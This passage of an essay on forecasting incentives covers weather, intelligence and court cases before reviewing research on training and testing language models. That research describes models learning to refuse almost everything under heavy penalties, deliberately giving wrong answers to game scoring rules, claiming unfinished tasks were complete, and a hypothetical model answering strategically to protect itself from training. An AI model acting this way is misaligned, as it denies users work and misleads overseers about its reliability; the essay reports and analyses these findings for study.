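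Daily scoring doesn't fully explain the striking contrast between weather forecasting and intelligence. Weather forecasters have physical models and a century of records, while intelligence analysts often have to predict the actions of people who conceal their plans and may change them in response to a forecast. Weather forecasters also get far more practice. An early part of the Canadian research, which Defence R&D Canada presented, found 649 predictions in the memoranda that nine analysts wrote over 20 months. That is between three and four per analyst per month, and a weather forecaster makes that many in a few days.

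A better comparison is between forecasters who predict the same weather for different audiences. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim examined 14 months of forecasts by the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, at 42 places in the United States. They reported in 2008 that the channel's near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90% but not below 30%, and that it predicted too much rain overall. In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver reports that when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time.

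The usual explanation is that viewers are angrier about unexpected rain than about an unexpectedly dry day. Silver quotes a Weather Channel executive who admitted that an unbiased forecast would probably get the company into trouble. If that is right, the bias is strategic hedging against the error that viewers resent more. But Bickel and Kim trace the errors at low probabilities of rain to the channel's forecasting procedure, so at least part of the bias may have come from habit or convenience.

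A Brier score would penalise this kind of hedging. Anyone who knows the channel's record can correct for it by reading 20% as 5%, as long as the channel doesn't also say 20% when it believes the chance is 20%.

The Weather Service behaves differently when it has to issue a warning instead of a probability. Roughly seven in ten of its tornado warnings end without a confirmed tornado in the warned area. That can be reasonable, because a warning is a yes-or-no decision, and if a missed tornado does far more harm than an hour in the basement, it makes sense to warn when the chance is well below 50%. We therefore can't tell from a high rate of false alarms alone whether a forecaster is too cautious.

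### Blame after intelligence failures

Tetlock and Mellers argue that US intelligence agencies have had to make such yes-or-no decisions under pressure from critics whose complaints keep reversing. Critics blamed the agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of September 11, 2001, then for reading too much into the evidence when the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction. They call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has just been criticised for missing a threat lowers its threshold for raising the alarm. The false alarms that follow damage its credibility, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely.

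None of this makes the agency better at telling real threats from false ones. Suppose an agency rates the signs of unrest in many countries. The ratings of stable countries and of countries heading for collapse follow bell curves with the same spread, but the second group averages one standard deviation higher. If the agency warns only about countries at least 1.5 standard deviations above the stable average, it catches 31% of collapses and raises false alarms about 7% of stable countries. After a scandal over a missed collapse, it lowers the threshold to 0.5. An inquiry that looks only at misses would see an improvement, because the agency now catches 69% of collapses, but it also raises false alarms about 31% of stable countries.

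An agency could partly stay out of this argument by reporting probabilities. It could say 15%, and the policymaker could decide whether that was enough to act on. Tetlock and Mellers recommend measures of accuracy that keep these two judgments separate. They also warn that ping-pong pushes agencies to hide their track records, since a clear record gives critics more to attack.

Their account is plausible but mostly an argument. They give no count of warnings before and after each scandal, and they say their curves of possible gains in accuracy are speculative. The two scandals also concerned different countries and different kinds of evidence, so blame may not have caused the swing from one mistake to the other.

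Another weakness of inquiries as evidence about forecasters is that they begin only after a disaster. Defence R&D Canada notes that assessments of intelligence are often "autopsies of failures or near misses". The Canadian study was unusual because no failure had prompted it, and it found that the forecasts were mostly good. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that critics of US intelligence may be generalising from a handful of bad cases, but that nobody can check because the agencies don't systematically score their estimates.

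After the Iraq failure, the US agencies also adopted written standards for sound analysis, a form of process accountability. The standards are difficult to apply. In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters used them to grade 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, and the researchers recommend averaging the scores of at least three raters. Even if raters agreed, the standards could still be wrong. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that such norms grew out of the views of respected insiders, with little testing, and may even make analysis worse.

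### The L'Aquila trial

Case review can end in a criminal court. By early 2009, months of small tremors had frightened people in L'Aquila, in central Italy, and a local technician was making alarming predictions from radon gas measurements. The government's advisory commission on major risks met in the city on 31 March. According to the minutes, one seismologist said that a large earthquake like that of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could completely rule it out.

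Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department, was less guarded. In a television interview shortly before the meeting, he said the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists don't accept that small tremors make a large one less likely. When the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

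Italian prosecutors accused De Bernardinis and six scientists of involuntary manslaughter, alleging that they had assessed the earthquake risk superficially and given the public incomplete and contradictory information. Newspapers around the world wrongly reported that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. Families testified that relatives who used to spend the night outdoors after a tremor had stayed inside because they had been reassured. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for.

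The appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurance. It upheld his conviction for some of the deaths and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and his conviction a year later.

The appeal court upheld the conviction of the man who had said there was no danger and cleared the scientist who had said "unlikely". Its decision depended on who was responsible for what the public heard and was not a reward for hedging. The first court had convicted the scientist despite his caveat. Nobody at the meeting had given a probability that residents could weigh against the trouble of sleeping in a car. That probability might have been very small, since most swarms of tremors die away without a large earthquake, but still worth hearing.

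This is also why an overseer can learn so little from the trial about the quality of the advice. If the tremors had died away, the same meeting and interview would have led to no inquiry. If the commission had told everyone to leave and nothing had happened, people would have complained that it had caused panic.

The trial affected other advisors. The physicist Luciano Maiani, who then led the commission, resigned the day after the first verdict, saying it was impossible to work calmly under such conditions. A few months later, the authorities warned of possible further shocks in Garfagnana, a district of Tuscany. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors, but no large earthquake came. Some Italians attributed the warning to the L'Aquila case. It looks like an overcorrection from too little warning to too much, though a single false alarm can't show that fear of prosecution caused it.

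### Disclaimers in court

American courts have begun to deal with harmful answers from AI systems, and in one case disclaimers helped OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to win. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first responded that it couldn't open his link, then produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found out that the summary was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

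In May 2025 a trial court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a full trial. It gave three separate reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI's terms and the screen itself warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the chatbot made things up.
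- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or through the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure must prove. Here too the court counted the warnings in OpenAI's favour, along with its efforts to reduce errors.
- Walters had suffered no damage for which he could recover money.

The disclaimers therefore mattered to two of the three reasons, but OpenAI would have won without them. The facts were also unusually favorable to OpenAI, because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it. The case would have been harder if a reader had trusted the answer and passed it on. One trial court's decision also doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

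The warnings were general, which is a problem for an overseer. OpenAI gave them to everyone, whether an answer was right or wrong, and the embezzlement story itself came without any sign of doubt. They protected the company in court but did not help Riehl tell this false answer from a true one. A company that wants only to avoid liability might therefore prefer a blanket warning to a calibrated probability, which would take more work and leave a record that others could score.

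In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline's rules didn't allow that, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with those rules. A tribunal in British Columbia still ordered the airline to compensate him. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

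A later German ruling was also stricter. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement.

These cases differ in too many ways to show that the disclaimers determined the outcomes. One concerned defamation in a private chat, another a company's advice to its own customer, and the third a public post under German law. All three chatbots had also given false information as fact, rather than with a probability such as "10% likely", so none of the rulings settles what a company owes to someone who relied on a low probability and was unlucky.

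## Training experiments on language models

The developer of an AI advisor can use the scoring rule to train it, usually through reinforcement learning, whereas a court or an intelligence agency can only judge the advice it receives. In training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. The program then adjusts the model to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

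Suppose a model gives eight forecasts, ranging from 5% to 40%, of the chance that a supplier will fail, and the supplier does fail. The 40% forecast gets the best Brier score, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to it. That may be a mistake, since the supplier may have been unlucky. Over thousands of questions such mistakes largely cancel out, and the model shifts towards the way of answering that gets the best average score. This can happen even if the model has no information about the scoring rule and no goal of scoring well.

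### Right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

Developers often give a model's answer 1 point if it is right and 0 otherwise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

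Their argument covers tests as well as training, because developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A later paper by the same team, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how such grading discourages a remedy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each factual question twice and withheld its answer if the two attempts disagreed. The share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, which looks worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the same remedy raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

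In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training a model with right-or-wrong grading. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the model's calibration error was 0.37 when it had to state its confidence. Training studies usually report calibration error as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, without squaring it, so 0.37 means 37 percentage points. Claiming certainty every time would have produced the same error, because 37% of the answers were wrong.

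### Making wrong answers cost something

The classic remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is above 75%. For a cost of L, the threshold is L/(1 + L). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which uses this reward in training, suggests a cost of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

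| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected points from answering at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |
| 100 | 99% | −29.30 |

(The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues pairs the 75% threshold with a cost of 2. That is a slip, since their own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can limit its guesses to questions where guessing is harmless. But knowing the penalty doesn't guarantee good judgement. In their 2026 study, four leading models from late 2025 all scored below zero when a wrong answer lost the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

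An overseer who wants probabilities learns little from this kind of exam, because an answer shows only that the model's confidence is above the threshold.

### Too much reward for caution teaches hedging

Setting the penalty for errors too high has the opposite effect. If users would want an answer from 75% confidence upwards but errors lose 9 points, training favours abstaining when confidence is between 75% and 90%. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a common reward scheme, with 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, fixes the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for abstaining that runs from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. But if that reward falls linearly as the success rate rises, the break-even point is still 50%, and only the size of the difference in expected reward between answering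 and abstaining changes.

Even a sensible penalty for errors can make a model far too cautious. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 40% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.6 points on the easier questions and loses an average of 1.4 on the harder ones, so the best policy is to answer only the easier ones. But a model that starts by answering everything loses an average of 0.4 points per question, and training may reduce its general willingness to answer before it learns to tell the two kinds of question apart.

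Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that, under certain conditions, the model keeps refusing more often until it refuses almost everything. Once it rarely answers, it rarely earns the points that would reverse the trend. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the original model, but its effect fades at the same rate. The average score rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In one experiment, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model later began to answer again, but Che and colleagues ran that test only once.

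Many developers add to the problem by dividing the scores in each group of answers by their spread. If seven of eight answers are "I don't know" and the eighth is wrong, this division makes the wrong answer count the same whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A penalty of 4.5 points should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but Che and colleagues show that this threshold falls to 50% when answers other than "I don't know" are this rare.

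The proposed solution is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence, and to base its reward on both. Users can then decide which answers are too doubtful to act on.

### Rewarding the answer and the number together

Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B in this way. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A model that has probability p of being right and reports it honestly expects

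p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model gains both from choosing the answer most likely to be right and from reporting that probability honestly.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
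| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. The Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62% of the time and gave 62% as its confidence in every answer would score about 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer reporting certainty, and only a little from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

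The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the right-or-wrong model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration.

The combined reward is closely related to the exam with penalties. Suppose the model states a confidence c and the examiner then draws a threshold t at random. If c is above t, the answer counts, earning 1 point if right and losing t/(1 − t) if wrong. Otherwise it counts as "I don't know". If the model overstates c, its answer counts at some thresholds where it loses points on average, and if it understates c, its answer doesn't count at some thresholds where it would gain them. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence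 Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewards built from such thresholds never favour deliberate errors. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often than high ones, in proportion to 1 − t, the average reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

### Rewards that a model can game

A proper scoring rule alone is a dangerous reward for a model that chooses its own answers. Under the Brier score, a model that is 60% sure of its best answer has an expected penalty of 0.24. It can reduce the penalty to zero by giving a useless answer that is certain to be wrong and honestly stating 0% confidence in it.

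Adding a point for correctness removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers only if the point is large enough compared with the confidence score. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that answers honestly and has probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On those questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence does better because it scores zero.

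Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn this trick. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, an even smaller model, after training on questions similar to those Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | A deliberate error pays when the chance of being right is | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
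| Correctness and double Brier | below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | below 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | anything short of 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the model gave up mostly on the harder questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The theory shows when giving up would earn a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to do it in training. On one set of mathematics problems, both the double Brier and the logarithmic reward reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, the model trained with double Brier still solved 31.9% of the hard problems, compared with 32.3% when trained on correctness alone, even though giving up on many of them would have earned a higher reward. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to about a fifth kept accuracy close to normal.

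Rewards that give honest reports the highest average score can still differ in how they treat small errors. Some penalise a model more for being 20 percentage points overconfident than for being 20 points underconfident, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues found that models generally ended up less overconfident when their training rewards penalised overconfidence more heavily. A developer can therefore encourage some hedging without making it the best policy.

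### Five proper rules for the same forecasts

An advisor that forecasts outside events has less room for this trick, since it can't improve its score by making a supplier fail. A developer can then use a proper scoring rule as the whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five such rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The team included the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the developers of the supply-chain forecaster from the first section.

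The researchers started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 8,041 yes/no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. The model received summaries of news articles from before the forecast date and gave a probability for an event 7 to 90 days away. The researchers trained on 7,076 questions and kept 965 for testing. They used the same data, settings and number of training steps for every scoring rule, and did not reward the quality of the model's reasoning.

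Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they tried the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome, p, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rules give decision thresholds unequal weight, whereas the Brier score weights them equally. One emphasises low probabilities, and the other emphasises probabilities near 50% so strongly that a threshold of 5% counts about a hundred-thousandth as much as one of 50%.

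The last column of the table gives the chance that the model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. This measures how informative the forecasts are, and random guessing scores 0.5. The bottom row shows, for comparison, a forecaster who always answers 28.5%, the share of test events that happened.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Ranking of events |
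|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Weighted to low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Weighted near 50% | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Always 28.5% | 0.204 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.5 |

The untrained model beat the yardstick by 0.018 on the Brier score. Training with the Brier reward more than doubled that lead, to 0.039. The improvement of 0.021 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.01, although that calculation treats questions about the same war or the same tariffs as independent.

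The untrained model gave too many high probabilities, and training lowered its forecasts. The researchers estimate that correcting this bias accounts for a little over half of the gain from the Brier reward, and better use of the evidence for most of the rest. They compared the trained models with the untrained model, not with a statistically recalibrated version of it, so the benefit of training over simple recalibration is probably smaller than 0.021.

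The rule weighted near 50% barely improved calibration. It gives almost no reward for telling a 2% risk from a 10% risk, and 71.5% of the test events didn't happen, so many good forecasts had to be low. Such a rule is a poor choice for a developer who wants useful warnings about unlikely failures, even though it is strictly proper. The researchers also rounded anything below 0.1% up to that figure before scoring, so training with any of the rules couldn't teach the model to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

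The same rule also produced by far the longest answers, averaging 2,692 tokens (pieces of words) against 454 with the logarithmic reward. No rule penalized length, which matters in the theory of effort, and here the extra writing didn't improve the forecasts.

Differences among the leading rules are less certain. Turtel and colleagues trained once with each rule, then ran three more comparisons of only the logarithmic and Brier rewards, from different random starting points. The logarithmic reward now had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the two tied on ranking events. The logarithmic reward remained better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, but its worst run had an error of 0.063, which is within the Brier runs' range of 0.059 to 0.073.

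Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, and the team built its questions with the company's proprietary software. The company therefore has an interest in showing that this kind of training works. The tests covered only one model and one set of questions.

### Training a model to agree

Human raters may reward agreement instead of accuracy, which can teach a model to endorse whatever the user believes (sycophancy). *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether such training also damages calibration. The model, Qwen3-8B, earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording earned up to 0.5 more.

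Calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. After sycophancy training, the model's calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, up from 0.097, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). A copy trained on ordinary correct answers had an error of 0.099. After a statistical correction, the error was 0.042 for the sycophancy-trained model, 0.037 for that copy and 0.060 for the original model.

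This is weak evidence that sycophancy training is harmless. The training was short, and the original model had already resisted the planted answer in two of three sampled conversations. Sahoo also measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to options A to D, not by what it wrote. Users see only the text, and a model might learn to sound certain there without any change in those probabilities.

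### Honest reporting or a local habit

A model can score well after training without having learned to report its real uncertainty. The score depends only on the stated number and the outcome, so training also favours any shortcut that gives the right numbers on the training questions.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked for such a shortcut. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, their predictions correlated with their accuracy on new topics at 0.73.

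But the predictions tracked different things on different material. On arithmetic, where the new topics were close to the training topics, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical questions from unfamiliar fields, they correlated more closely with how consistently the model would choose the same option (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Consistency and accuracy usually go together, but not when a model makes the same mistake every time, and on many such questions the trained model predicted success. In other tests of this kind, models also learned to track consistency early in training, and accuracy only later and only near the training material.

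In the supplier example, a model that always treats late tax payments as harmless will rate the firm as safe every time someone asks. If its confidence reflects how consistently it gives the same answer, it will be both confident and wrong. The model isn't hedging strategically, and may even be honestly reporting how firmly it holds its answer, but the number will still mislead anyone who reads it as the chance of being right.

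The researchers trained a separate version of each model to predict accuracy, and that version could no longer answer questions. A model that learns to answer and to judge its answers together might learn something different, so the experiment is limited evidence about advisors.

### New topics and open-ended advice

Training carries over to new topics to some extent. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model trained with the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.21 on six datasets not used in training, compared with 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.40 before any training. That is a large improvement, but a probability that is off by 21 percentage points on average is still a poor guide to action. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

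*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports transfer between less similar subjects. A small model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on obscure factual questions, with calibration comparable to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It got very few of those questions right, so it could have achieved much of the improvement by reporting low confidence on every question. The model also did well on measures that depend less on accuracy, which suggests that it could tell its better answers from its worse ones. The paper concludes that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The findings of Yax and colleagues suggest a more modest explanation, that part of what transfers is a sense of how settled an answer is.

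There is much less evidence about open-ended advice. These training experiments used questions with a single answer that a program could check. A manager might instead ask for a two-page memo on whether to keep a supplier, which would contain many claims of varying importance, some of them impossible to check. Tan and colleagues describe a proposal to attach a confidence to every sentence and score that confidence logarithmically, according to whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. Without a separate reward for usefulness, a model could score well by filling the memo with safe, obvious statements.

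Another approach edits the advisor's wording without training it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that figure using past results, and have a language model rewrite the answer with phrases such as "probably" that fit the corrected figure. Across five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58% on familiar kinds of question. The tests used question-answering datasets, and language models, instead of human readers, judged how confident the phrases sounded. Neither these tests nor the training experiments show whether an advisor that gives good percentages on short questions would also choose the right words in a memo.

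## How released models hedge and how well they forecast

Most overseers can't retrain the AI advisor they use, so they have to judge a released model by its behaviour. To tell strategic hedging from a cautious habit, a tester can repeat a question and change only the description of how someone will judge the answer.

### The same question under a different judge

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The questions had exact answers, such as the day of the week a date falls on. In one set of prompts they praised the model for hedging when unsure, and in the other for confident, concise answers. Each set had 48 runs, half with a medium amount of reasoning and half with a high amount.

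The model hedged in 7 of 48 runs with wording that praised caution and in 2 of 48 with wording that praised confidence. It gave four confident wrong answers under the first wording and eight under the second. At medium reasoning, accuracy was 62.5% under both wordings, but at high reasoning it was 79% with praise for caution and 67% with praise for confidence. These differences fit the theory of incentives, but the samples are small. Chance alone would produce a gap in hedging at least this large about one time in six.

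The prompts openly asked for one style or the other, so the model may have just followed instructions, and even a reliable gap wouldn't be evidence of a hidden strategy. Such a gap would still matter to an overseer comparing two advisors, because a difference in their caution could come from how the requests were worded.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared prompts that warned of a review with prompts that didn't. At each level of reasoning, the model gave two confident wrong answers in 24 runs with the warning and four without it. But the prompt with the warning also asked for the steps of the calculation, while the other asked for only a brief final answer. Writing out the steps may have prevented errors.

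A third test suggests that the model hedges partly out of habit, because it hedged even when hedging could only lower its score. The researchers asked for exactly three references to publications, with no hedging. Many answers hedged anyway, which made them invalid. When the prompt instead allowed the model to admit uncertainty, about three quarters of its answers gave no references, and the scoring counted these as correct.

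### Hedging that doesn't follow the evidence

A useful hedge gets stronger as the evidence gets weaker. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models choose words that match the numbers they are given. Each model received 100 estimates of an event's probability, such as the chance of a catastrophic flood. It then had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

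GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, always chose the same phrase for the same input. Its likelihood phrases were, on average, 8 percentage points from the middle of the ranges experts assign to them. Seven other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

All nine models did much worse at describing certainty. They used the same few middling phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whether the 100 estimates agreed closely or not. Giving them summary figures instead of the raw estimates didn't help. The stakes made no consistent difference, although the cases ranged from cancer to restaurant recommendations. An advisor that hedged to avoid blame would probably hedge more about cancer, so the models' hedging looks like a habit.

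Leaving some uncertainty phrases unused may be less of a fault than the scores make it seem. For events with roughly even odds, the estimates typically strayed about 7 percentage points from their average in the least certain cases and less than 2 in the most certain. None of these cases deserved "completely uncertain", but the scoring still penalised models for not using every phrase. When the researchers compared the phrases with the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

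Models can also hedge too little. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user's tastes were clear, had become doubtful or had changed. In one, a user who had said she liked savoury food later mentioned exploring local bakeries. In doubtful cases like this, human judges wanted the assistant to act on the old preference only 8.5% of the time. They preferred it to hedge, ask a question or check first.

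The eight models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of these cases and gave a suitable reply in only 37%. They were better at recognizing suitable replies, picking one 82% of the time when they had to choose among four ready-made replies, two of them suitable. When the prompt named the right approach, they followed it on 95% of turns.

This evidence concerns tastes rather than forecasts, and other language models graded the free replies. Still, the gap suggests that an overseer who quizzes an advisor about when it should express doubt may get good answers that don't carry over to its advice.

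### Signs of strategic answering

A model's written reasoning could give more direct evidence of strategy. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but recognises that the grader expects another. It writes that giving the expected answer would keep training from eroding its honesty, and then gives that answer. An overseer who saw only the answer would notice nothing unusual.

Even the written reasoning would show only that the model had considered how its answer might affect its training, not that this consideration determined the answer. A model that had simply learned to give graders what they expect would choose the same answer.

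An advisor can also please its judge by hiding doubt. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a first-hand account from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often claimed to have finished long tasks when they hadn't, if the results were hard to check. They mentioned skipped work only in passing, in a list of limitations. When the user asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

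The author suspects that training rewarded work that looked complete, and doubts that the models were pursuing a deliberate plan. This is one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and the author predicted that the problem would probably shrink a lot within a year. The experience still suggests that asking an advisor directly what it left out is an easy precaution.

### When several agents share the work

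When an advisor is made of several AI agents, each agent may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of nine on the same tasks, using the same model. Each team had one manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

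Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An overseer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from how capable the model is or from its results on another task.

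The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group treats a problem as someone else's. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous results. They were also less likely to fix the ones they noticed. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of that improvement these three behaviours explain.

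| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The safety document contained the safety requirements, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected testing, so the researchers infer that it made individual agents more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

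The explained shares should be treated with some caution because they rest on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read each team's transcripts after learning how well its program had performed. The researchers told it to support every label with a quotation, but knowing the outcome could bias a human reviewer, and it may have biased the model too. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task. Still, the effect of the safety lead on the sepsis results doesn't depend on those labels, so an overseer who divides advice among several agents has good reason to make one of them responsible for all of it.

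### The ForecastBench standings

The best-known public record of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 yes/no questions about future events. A program generates half of them from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants see the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. (For simplicity, "price" here includes the crowd forecasts on platforms where nobody bets.)

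The published score is called the Brier Index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √B),

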